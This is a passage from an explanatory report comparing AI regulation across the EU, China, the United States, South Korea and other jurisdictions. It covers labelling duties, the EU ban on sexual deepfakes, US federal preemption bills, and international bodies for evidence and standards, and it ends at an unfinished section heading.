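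Companies had little time to prepare. The law firm Reed Smith's commentary, *Always read the label*, notes that the Commission published its final guidelines less than two weeks before the duties began. The Digital Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, but it did not postpone the other transparency duties. Text is among the harder kinds of content to mark because anyone can retype it. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark Claude's text, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

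A new ban took effect on the same day in December. It covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law in either of two cases:

- It intends the system to produce such material.
- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain the material without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

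A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the banned purpose. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with €15 million or 3% for missing marks (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For both fines, the higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower to small firms.

The second condition is more important. Makers of "nudification" apps advertise what their apps do, but a general image generator can produce the same pictures even if its provider never intended it to. The ban gives that provider a reason to filter requests and fix known ways around the filters. The Act exempts purely personal use, so prosecutors have to rely on criminal law against people who use an app privately.

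### China's checks before launch

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service to the public. Its Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, require services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice this covers most public chatbots, and companies complete the process before launch. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration, which also supervises online content. The Measures do not cover research models and internal company tools that the public cannot use.

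The assessment largely tests the model's answers. A technical document issued in 2024 by China's cybersecurity standards committee required companies to prepare at least 2,000 questions covering dangers such as subversion, discrimination and infringement of others' rights. At least 90% of a sample of answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse nearly all of a separate set of questions without refusing too many harmless ones. A company that builds an app on an already filed model can follow a shorter procedure and register with its local regulator.

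Wang and Barocas doubted that tests before release could work for a model with no fixed task. China's procedure avoids part of that difficulty because officials decide in advance which answers count as failures. But many of those failures are political, so the test enforces censorship as well as screening for discrimination. A country that protects political speech would need very different questions to use the same procedure.

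Labelling rules followed in September 2025. Providers must add a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The audible label may be a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell the public whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. Users may ask for a file without the visible or audible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

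### American consumer, sector and state law

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, as Prabhakar and colleagues note. Federal agencies use their existing powers, and states supply many of the binding rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

Consumer law is the broadest of these instruments. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as exaggerating what a chatbot can do or breaking a promise about users' data. Laws for particular sectors are narrower and often more exact. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the main reasons, even if a model made the assessment. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's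 prior consent to use them.

State law fills some of the gaps. Tennessee protects people's voices against unauthorised imitation and can hold the maker of a tool liable if the tool's main purpose is such imitation. California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are children to take breaks. How far federal law may displace such statutes is politically disputed.

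American and European law treat sexual deepfakes differently. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The new European ban applies to the system that makes the images. A victim needs both kinds of rule, because removal comes after people have seen the image, and a ban on the tool doesn't remove copies already in circulation.

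### One cloned voice under three systems

Suppose one company releases an open-weight voice model, and another builds a voice-cloning app on it. A fraudster takes a clip of a woman's son from a social platform and uses the app to copy his voice. The fraudster sends her a recorded plea for money through the platform's messaging service, then telephones her in the same voice.

| Party | European Union | China | United States |
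|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | No marking duty for the model alone, though the Commission encourages marks | Security assessment and filing if it runs a public service of the kind covered | No general federal duty to mark; consumer law covers its own deceptive or unfair conduct |
| Application maker | Mark the audio and provide a means of detection | Verify users' identities, prompt them to get the son's consent, and label the audio | Obey consumer law and, in some states, laws on voices or marking |
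| Platform | Respond to notices about illegal content it hosts; preserving marks is voluntary | Check published content for hidden labels and label it | Few duties, because federal law largely shields it from liability for users' content |
| Police | Investigate the fraud under national criminal law | Investigate, and work with banks to stop payments urgently | Investigate under federal wire-fraud law or state law |

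In Europe, the app maker has the clearest duty. The transparency duties cover systems, so a company that released only a model does not have to mark the output. A fraudster with some technical skill can run that model without the app, and then no company has to mark the recording. A foreign app may also fall outside the duties, because the guidelines say that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the Union should not by itself bring a provider under them if it never offered its system there.

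The Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use, but the Commission treats any activity that regularly earns a person money as professional. A habitual fraudster would therefore seem to be required to give each victim a clear label, while a first-time fraudster might not be, though neither will provide one.

Even a properly marked recording may not help the mother. Telephone lines carry no file metadata and compress the sound, which may damage a watermark, and few people would think of running a detector during a frightening call. The mark is more useful to the police afterwards, as evidence that the voice was synthetic. It may not lead them to the culprit, because the Commission does not require providers to keep a full history of where content came from.

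Chinese law gives investigators more information. The app maker should know who the user is, and a 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires banks, telephone companies and internet firms to detect suspicious activity. But a downloaded model or foreign tool leaves no such record of the user, and the duty to label posts does little about private messages or telephone calls. The rules also greatly reduce privacy, since everyone who clones a voice for a lawful reason must give up anonymity too.

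American protections against AI-enabled fraud are weakest before the crime occurs. Wire-fraud law clearly covers the fraudster, but the duties of the maker of the AI app depend heavily on the state and on how the company markets its product. Payment protections are also weak, because federal law limits a customer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers but generally does not require a refund when the customer was tricked into sending the money.

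None of the three systems reliably stops a fraudster who works from abroad with a model on a private computer. The bank may be the best place to intervene, because delaying an unusual transfer works whichever tool made the voice. For this fraud, a payment rule probably protects the mother better than a labelling rule. Labels are more useful for public deepfakes, where journalists and platforms have time to check them.

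### What twenty middle powers have enacted

Most governments have neither a leading developer at home nor a statute as detailed as the EU's. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, published in August 2026, covers nineteen countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer by the survey's definition. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance for rules on general-purpose AI. They used the same search terms in every jurisdiction and recorded each relevant provision separately. They counted a rule as absent only after completing a search and showing the results to an outside expert.

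The search found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, containing 382 relevant provisions. Only 85 of these (22%) are in binding law, and more than half of those come from the EU and Brazil. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. The researchers divided the provisions among four areas, which cover the stages of a danger from its discovery to its aftermath, and some provisions belong to more than one area.

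| Governance area | What the researchers looked for | Main counts |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | Duties to look for dangers to a whole sector or society | 16 jurisdictions have at least one provision; fewer than a quarter of provisions require anyone to send the results to a named authority |
| Evaluation and verification | Duties to test models or systems, or to check claims about them | 136 provisions, 6 of them in binding law; 2 of the 6 reach the company that built the model |
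| Prohibitions and monitoring | Bans, and ways to notice when someone breaks them | 127 prohibitions, 56% of which name no way to detect a breach |
| Serious incident reporting | Duties to notify someone after grave harm | 27 provisions, 3 of which state both a deadline and a consequence for not reporting |

Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, so governments broadly agree on what needs attention. They have been much slower to require anything of developers. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that can evaluate AI, such as a safety institute, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Under the evaluation provisions, companies and agencies usually test themselves.

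Governments have mostly relied on existing institutions. Of the 144 public bodies in the survey, nearly four in five existed before they took on AI, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. This is often sensible. A financial supervisor already knows its banks and can press them to follow even non-binding guidance. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, for example, tells firms to file a report when a deepfake arouses suspicion, which could help in a case like the cloned voice. But existing reporting channels usually keep their original triggers, so if an AI failure causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction, nobody may have to report it.

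The counts probably understate the pressure on companies in some countries. Japan has no binding provision in the survey, yet a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, shopping chatbots began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it. The comparison favors the EU somewhat, because the researchers based their categories partly on the AI Act. They left out defence and national security, so some rules on the most serious dangers may be missing. They used AI for much of the extraction and some translation, though outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

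### South Korea's law

South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the survey, apart from the EU, that places binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI. Its Framework Act took effect in January 2026, and an Enforcement Decree sets out the details. The Act regulates both uses and models. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and must label its output. They have further duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical care and loan decisions. Providers of the most powerful systems must assess and manage risks.

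The third group is small because it includes only systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, are among the most advanced of their time, and meet a test of how severe their effects could be. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean figure, poses systemic risk, but lets the provider argue otherwise. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the stricter European duties by default and be exempt from the corresponding Korean ones.

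The Korean statute also lacks a channel for reporting serious incidents. Under financial-sector guidelines, firms should immediately tell their supervisor about AI incidents that could endanger the wider financial system, but the guidelines are voluntary and carry no penalty for failing to report. When the researchers finished their work, the government was consulting on a notice for the most powerful systems that may close part of this gap. The Act's own penalties are light, with fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing them.

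Even so, South Korea shows that a country without a frontier developer can bind the companies that build models. It also shows that a compute threshold does little about everyday harm. A voice-cloning model needs only a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations, so the labelling duty, rather than the rules for powerful systems, would matter in the mother's case.

### Rules on uses and rules on models

So far, governments have mostly regulated uses. Of the survey's 127 bans, 90 concern a use, 24 concern a system's capabilities, and 13 concern a harmful result. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. The United Kingdom is typical. Its twelve binding provisions are all in its laws on online safety and on crime and policing, and none imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

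There is good reason for this preference, because most capabilities have honest uses as well as harmful ones. The software that deceives the mother can also recreate the voice of a patient with throat cancer. The two cases differ in consent and purpose, which an inspector cannot determine by examining the model. Rules on use can also build on existing law, and a country with no developers of its own can enforce them against local employers, banks and platforms. Leicht recommends that middle powers concentrate on how companies deploy AI, which most of them already do, according to the survey.

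One reason to regulate models is that an inspector can test a capability before release, whereas a ban on a use is usually enforced only after somebody has broken it. Another is that the provider controls the source of some harms. According to the survey, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. Every product built on the model inherits the result. If the provider doesn't fix the problem, some app makers won't either, and the rest will have to duplicate each other's work.

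A rule on models needs a clear test, but few such tests exist. None of the 127 prohibitions includes a capability threshold at which it takes effect, and most of the provisions on safety testing do not define a failing result. Without that definition, a provider can comply fully by testing its own model and publishing a reassuring summary.

It is also uncertain how far one country's model rules would protect people elsewhere. The survey cites an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write more documents for Europe. Another argument it cites is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself and would be costly to vary by country, so companies that sign the code will tend to apply them worldwide. Both may be right, since a company could limit the extra paperwork to Europe while making the same changes to its model everywhere.

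One possible compromise, found in the EU's newest rules, is to regulate the finished system. Under the ban on sexual deepfakes, a provider may develop the underlying technical capability but may not release a system that would foreseeably produce such images unless it has adequate safeguards. This works because the forbidden output is fairly easy to define, and the provider can often block it more easily than anyone else. In hiring, however, whether a rejection is unfair depends on the job, the applicants and the employer's reasons. Most of the duty should therefore stay with the employer, and the provider should supply the information needed to check for discrimination.

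For everyday harms, rules on use are the better default, along with rules on the system where a provider can recognise and block the harmful output. Rules on the model itself are better kept for the severe dangers that Wang and Barocas exempt from their own preference for rules on use.

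## Dividing power inside a country or union

The domestic tier is itself divided between levels of government. A chatbot sold in the United States may have to comply with federal law and the laws of several states, while one sold in the European Union may answer to both an EU office in Brussels and a national authority in Madrid. Americans are still arguing about who should write the rules. The EU largely settled this question when it passed the AI Act, and its main difficulty now is getting national authorities ready to enforce the rules.

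### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by describing in a statute which ones it displaces. Courts can also infer preemption where Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left no room for state rules, where nobody could obey both laws, or where a state law obstructs Congress's goals.

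A federal statute can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The Center for American Progress (2025) offers the Clean Air Act as a model of a floor, which is accurate for the Act's rules on factories and power stations. For new cars, though, the Act generally bars every state except California from setting its own emission standards, and other states may copy California's. An AI model is more like a car than a power station, because a company makes one design and sells it nationwide, and this weakens the example as support for a floor.

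An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal executive branch. Congress has not voted on it, so it cannot cancel a state statute by itself. It can only direct officials to use powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives them. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only within the authority Congress gave it. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for State AI Regulation* notes that in 2016 an appeals court overturned a federal attempt to override North Carolina and Tennessee laws restricting city broadband networks.

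### The order of December 2025

Congress had already refused to clear the field. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. President Trump returned to the subject in November, demanding "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes, and signed an order a month later (Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, sets out the sequence). The order, dated 11 December, worked through four indirect routes:

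- The attorney general was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them.
- The federal communications and trade regulators were to consider whether their existing powers could override state rules.
- White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

The inclusion of a fourth route implies that the other three might not be enough. A lawsuit must allege a constitutional or statutory violation, and the president cannot put conditions on federal money unless Congress has allowed them. The order also told the advisers to exempt certain state laws from the bill, including those on child safety and on a state's own purchases of AI. The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce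 Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

### Colorado's law in court

The order criticised one state statute by name, Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The Act required developers and deployers of systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The order claimed that this requirement could force models to produce false results. Colorado's legislature had already postponed the Act from February to June 2026 after complaints from businesses.

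In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act, arguing among other things that it violated freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. It argued that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by exempting uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department did not argue that the president's order had displaced the Act, which would have been hard to argue.

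Colorado agreed not to enforce the Act while the case was on hold, and in May the legislature replaced it before it took effect. The new law, due to start in January 2027, drops the general duty of care and focuses on telling people when an automated system has influenced an important decision, explaining unfavourable results and letting people ask for human review. The legislature made the change before any court had ruled on whether the original was constitutional. It is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed, since the Act already had many critics in Colorado, including the governor who had signed it.

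### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from adopting, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that "development" covered everything a developer does or directs before deployment.

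Trahan's staff listed the main consequences in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

| State law | What it deals with | Effect of the June draft |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Safety duties on frontier developers | Similar federal duties replace them |
| California's AB 2013 | Public summaries of training data | Suspended; federal transparency reports come only from frontier developers |
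| Part of California's SB 942 | Watermarks in AI-generated images, audio and video | Suspended; a federal agency writes voluntary standards |
| Laws on deploying, distributing or using AI | Companion chatbots, for example | Left alone |
| General laws and common-law claims | Civil rights, employment, copyright, privacy, child sexual abuse material, product liability | Left alone |

The staff described the three laws in the first row as "federalized", a gentler word than "preempted". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft itself did not distinguish between the two. State attorneys general would have helped enforce the federal duties, but state legislatures could not have added to them.

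The federal duties would have applied to developers with gross revenue above $50 million whose models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in South Korea's law. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have counted as large. Each large developer would have had to hire an auditor licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within a year of enactment, and again every six months. The auditor would have checked whether the company obeyed the law and whether its precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate. DLA Piper reports that this duty, too, would have expired after three years, so a company that waited for the first deadline would have faced four or five audits.

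The preemption covered the development of any model, while the federal duties applied only to developers that reached both 10²⁶ operations and $50 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell could have trained a model above the computing threshold without being subject to these federal duties or to state development laws. States also could not have required the maker of a small voice-cloning model to build in a watermark during training, although ordinary fraud law would still have applied.

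The line between development and deployment would also have been hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law, which probably survives if it governs how a company offers the chatbot to the public, although a court might treat the same law as a rule on development if complying means changing how the company trains or tests the model before release. Colorado's original Act would have raised this problem because it imposed duties on developers to prevent discrimination by employers and lenders.

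Reactions to the draft split along unusual lines. Maldonado (2026), in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, praised its combination of transparency, licensed auditors and a single federal standard. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because of its preemption clause. The White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). House Democrats working on AI rejected the draft within hours, and the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026) said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

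### A narrower bill, and Anthropic's alternative

Obernolte and Trahan returned on 23 July with the FRONTIER Act, which keeps the frontier provisions and narrows the preemption. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models, independent auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still legislate on how people use AI, on minors and on their own procurement, and California's training-data law appears to fall outside the three areas. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare statutes already in force.

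The new bill also closes the gap for laboratories without revenue. Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer and has to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years also face annual compliance audits. When those figures reach $5 billion and $10 billion respectively, a licensed verifier assesses the company continuously. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation responded to the bill with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

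In October Politico published a third text, a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the government would license them and revoke the licences of those that fail. In an emergency, Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and the developer could generally go to court only after the secretary issued a final order.

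Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. The company conceded that the wording of this preemption clause was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A company drafting the law that will govern it has an obvious interest in the result, but the admission also shows how hard it is to write a preemption clause. The June draft had the same problem with the word "development".

### Congress after the November elections

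None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections and take over in January. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the new members to want heavier regulation, but any bill must get past a president who prefers a light touch or win two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws. A deal would probably have to trade stronger federal duties for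 some preemption of state law. Trahan tried a version of that deal in June, and her own party's AI commission turned it down.

### The case for one federal standard

Supporters of a single standard usually begin with compliance costs. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about a hundred AI measures enacted or adopted in 2025. That count is a better measure of the burden than the more than a thousand bills introduced that year, which the White House often cites, because companies have to obey only the bills that pass. The laws for frontier developers also overlap heavily, and Future of Privacy Forum finds that California, New York and Illinois require much the same framework, reports and whistleblower protection. California allows 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the other two allow 72 hours. A company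 that reports within 72 hours, or within 24 when that risk exists, therefore meets all three states' deadlines.

The cost argument is stronger for small firms. California's training-data law has no size threshold, so a start-up or a volunteer open-source project must provide the same kind of summary as a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If several states each required a different summary, the expense would fall hardest on developers with no legal department. But this argument supports exempting small developers, which a state can do itself.

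National security is a stronger reason. Only the federal government has the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is truly dangerous, and it can share that knowledge with allies. Bullock says the Trump administration's attitude changed markedly after April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model with exceptional hacking ability. In June the president set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models before release. Funding has not kept up with this responsibility, though. Trahan's staff put CAISI's appropriation at $15 million, while the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year.

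Another objection is that one state ends up governing everybody. Obernolte and Trahan observed that the most advanced systems are "built in one state and used in all 50". A Californian rule on training can change a product used in Texas, though Texans have no vote in California. The Supreme Court has tolerated substantial effects of this kind. In 2023 it upheld a Californian law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. Congress would therefore have to limit such effects itself. A state that relies partly on taxes from AI companies may also regulate them too lightly, and people elsewhere would share the harm from any disaster.

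### The case for state action

The best evidence for state experimentation is the federal draft. DLA Piper finds that its sections on transparency, audits and whistleblowers borrow heavily from California, New York and Illinois. California's law came first, and Illinois added independent audits, which the other two had not required. Virginia ordered a study of licensed verifiers without imposing any duties. Congress could then compare state laws instead of writing its own from scratch. So far the states have mostly tested wording, because their laws are too recent to show which deadline or penalty prevents more harm. A three-year suspension would have ended the experiment before it could show this.

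States have also been faster. California and New York both enacted frontier laws in the second half of 2025, and Illinois's legislature passed its bill the following spring. Acting quickly can lead to mistakes. Colorado passed a law in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it before anyone had to comply. But one state's mistake does not bind the other forty-nine, and Colorado corrected its own within two years.

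This speed matters more because Congress has not acted. In late September 2026, the only AI measure it could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor of state protection into a federal ceiling. That accurately describes the watermarking provision, which would have replaced a binding duty with a voluntary standard. It fits the frontier provisions less well, because they would have replaced state duties with federal ones that in some respects went further.

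The evidence favours federal rules for training and testing frontier models, where a state gains little from having its own rules and the federal government has knowledge that states lack. It does not favour suspending state law before a federal duty on the same subject is in force. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this than the June draft did, though a state that thought the federal audits too weak could still do nothing about it.

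### One rulebook and 27 enforcers in the EU

The AI Act works like a broad preemption clause. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in all 27 member states, and national governments may not add restrictions on developing, selling or using the AI systems the Act covers unless it allows them. It allows some, such as stricter national laws to protect workers. The EU sets most of the rules but divides the job of enforcing them.

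The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models and can demand information from them and seek fines. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or for running a power grid. The Digital Omnibus transferred some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office in 2026. The office now supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, with exceptions that include law enforcement and finance. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it. If a small German firm built the same tool on OpenAI's model, a German authority would supervise the tool and the AI Office would supervise the model.

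Central supervision suits general-purpose models because a model is the same in Lisbon and Helsinki, and 27 national teams would repeat each other's tests. Europe had also seen the alternative in data protection, where the country in which a company has its main European base takes the lead. For many American technology firms that country is Ireland, so its regulator had to handle cases for the whole continent. Hiring tools and medical devices suit national supervision better, because local inspectors speak the language, know the employers and hospitals, and often regulate them already.

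National supervision depends on national authorities. Each member state had to designate its authorities by 2 August 2025 and tell the Commission which one would be its single contact point. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified a contact point. Some of the other nineteen had chosen authorities without completing the formalities, so the count overstates the gap somewhat. But a company with a question, or a Spanish inspector with a complaint about a product from another country, could not be sure whom to contact. Centralised rules therefore did not guarantee equal protection, even though the law was the same everywhere.

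### What each system moves upward

| Subject | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier or general-purpose models | State laws in force; bills would move the rules to the federal level and share enforcement with states | EU rules, enforced by the AI Office |
| Summaries of training data | California requires them; the June draft would have suspended the duty | EU rules, enforced by the AI Office |
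| Marks on AI-generated content | Some state duties; the June draft preferred voluntary federal standards | EU rules, with enforcement shared between the AI Office and national authorities |
| Hiring and credit | Federal and state law side by side | EU rules, enforced mostly by national authorities |
| Military use and national security | Federal | National, outside the AI Act |

The EU and American proposals both assign regulation of the most capable models to the central level, because expertise is scarce and the models are used across internal borders. They differ on everyday uses. The EU sets common rules even for hiring software, because its authority to pass the AI Act comes mainly from its power to build a single market, which 27 different national laws would fragment. American proposals leave most rules on use to the states, partly because state consumer, employment and liability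 law already applies.

In Washington, national security is a main reason for taking power away from the states. In the European Union, however, the treaties leave national security to the member states, so the AI Office can examine a commercial model for dangers to the public but has no authority over a French or Polish system built only for military use.

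## International cooperation on standards, rights and evidence

No international body has power comparable to that of Congress, which can override a state's AI law, or the EU's AI Office, which can seek fines from companies across the Union. Governments that want to cooperate on AI have to persuade one another, so most of what they have produced is soft law. Cooperation that stops short of restricting development has four functions: gathering evidence, setting common standards, protecting rights and helping countries with little capacity of their own.

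| Body | Who takes part | Legal force | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts; over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers | None | Yearly review of research |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | None | Yearly summary of the evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and civil society | None | Yearly meeting and a summary by its chairs |
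| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | None | Joint tests, advice on testing methods |
| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | None | Declarations, voluntary company pledges |
| G7 Hiroshima process and OECD reporting framework | G7 governments; 31 reporting organisations | Voluntary | Principles, a code of conduct, company reports |
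| Council of Europe convention | European and other states, and the EU | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Duties on rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed by China in 2025 | Depends on its founding text | Planned help with capacity, coordination of rules |

### Evidence that governments share

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the first AI summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what dangers it creates and how well safeguards work. Because it makes no policy recommendations, governments with opposed policies can more easily use the same report, but they can also easily ignore it.

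The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar task but a broader mandate, though it does not cover military AI. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and approved its forty members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Most of the 117 countries that voted in favour did not take part in the British-hosted summit at Bletchley, so they may trust the panel's findings more than a report that originated there.

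The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting that the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) argued in September that governments already have the roadmap they need. If so, another round of discussion will help less than a government acting on what it has heard.

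Neither group of experts can learn from published research what an unreleased model can do. Governments need tests for that, and several have set up institutes to run them. The institutes of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed a network in November 2024. The network has since dropped the word "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

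In one joint exercise, members of the network tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. A laboratory in London or San Francisco could easily miss this, and few institutes could check ten languages on their own. The network gives its members no right of access to a company's models, so each institute depends on its own country's law or on a voluntary agreement with the developer. China, whose companies make many of the most widely used open-weight models, was not a founding member.

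The summits have brought the United States and China together more often. After Bletchley, governments met in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland is due to host the next meeting in 2027. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, but the United States and Britain refused to sign the one in Paris. A summit has no staff or permanent members, so each host can change the subject, and the titles moved from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. The summits' most durable product may be the Safety Report, which continues to appear whatever subject the host chooses.

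### Standards and company reports

Common standards can be as basic as a definition. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, and the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention use nearly the same wording. No government had to accept the definition, but legislators copied it because a company that is unsure whether its product counts as AI would rather settle the question once.

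Technical standards come mostly from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards institutes. ISO's standards are voluntary, but trade law gives them some force. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product should base its rules on a relevant international standard unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aim. A government with an unusual test for AI products may therefore have to justify it to its trading partners. This pressure helps prevent needless differences between national rules, but it is a drawback when the international standard is weak.

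The G7, a group of seven large democracies whose meetings the EU also attends, began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The process produced principles and a code of conduct with eleven recommended actions for developers of advanced AI. The OECD then built a reporting framework around the code. A developer answers a common list of questions about how it identifies risks, protects its models and handles incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

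Nineteen organisations reported in the first round in April 2025, and 31 had reported under version 2.0 by October 2026, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). Seven were Japanese in each round, so the growth came from outside Japan. A "Friends Group" of 69 countries and the EU supports the process, but its members only endorse the aims, so a larger group does not mean more company reports.

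The framework's weakness is that developers report on their own practices. A careless company can stay out or answer vaguely, and nobody inspects its laboratory. The reports still have some practical value, since a hospital choosing between two models can compare their developers' answers to the same question, and an American company that misrepresents its precautions to customers risks action by the Federal Trade Commission. An outside check on a few answers from each company would probably improve the framework more than adding another dozen participants.

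### One provenance mark crosses a border

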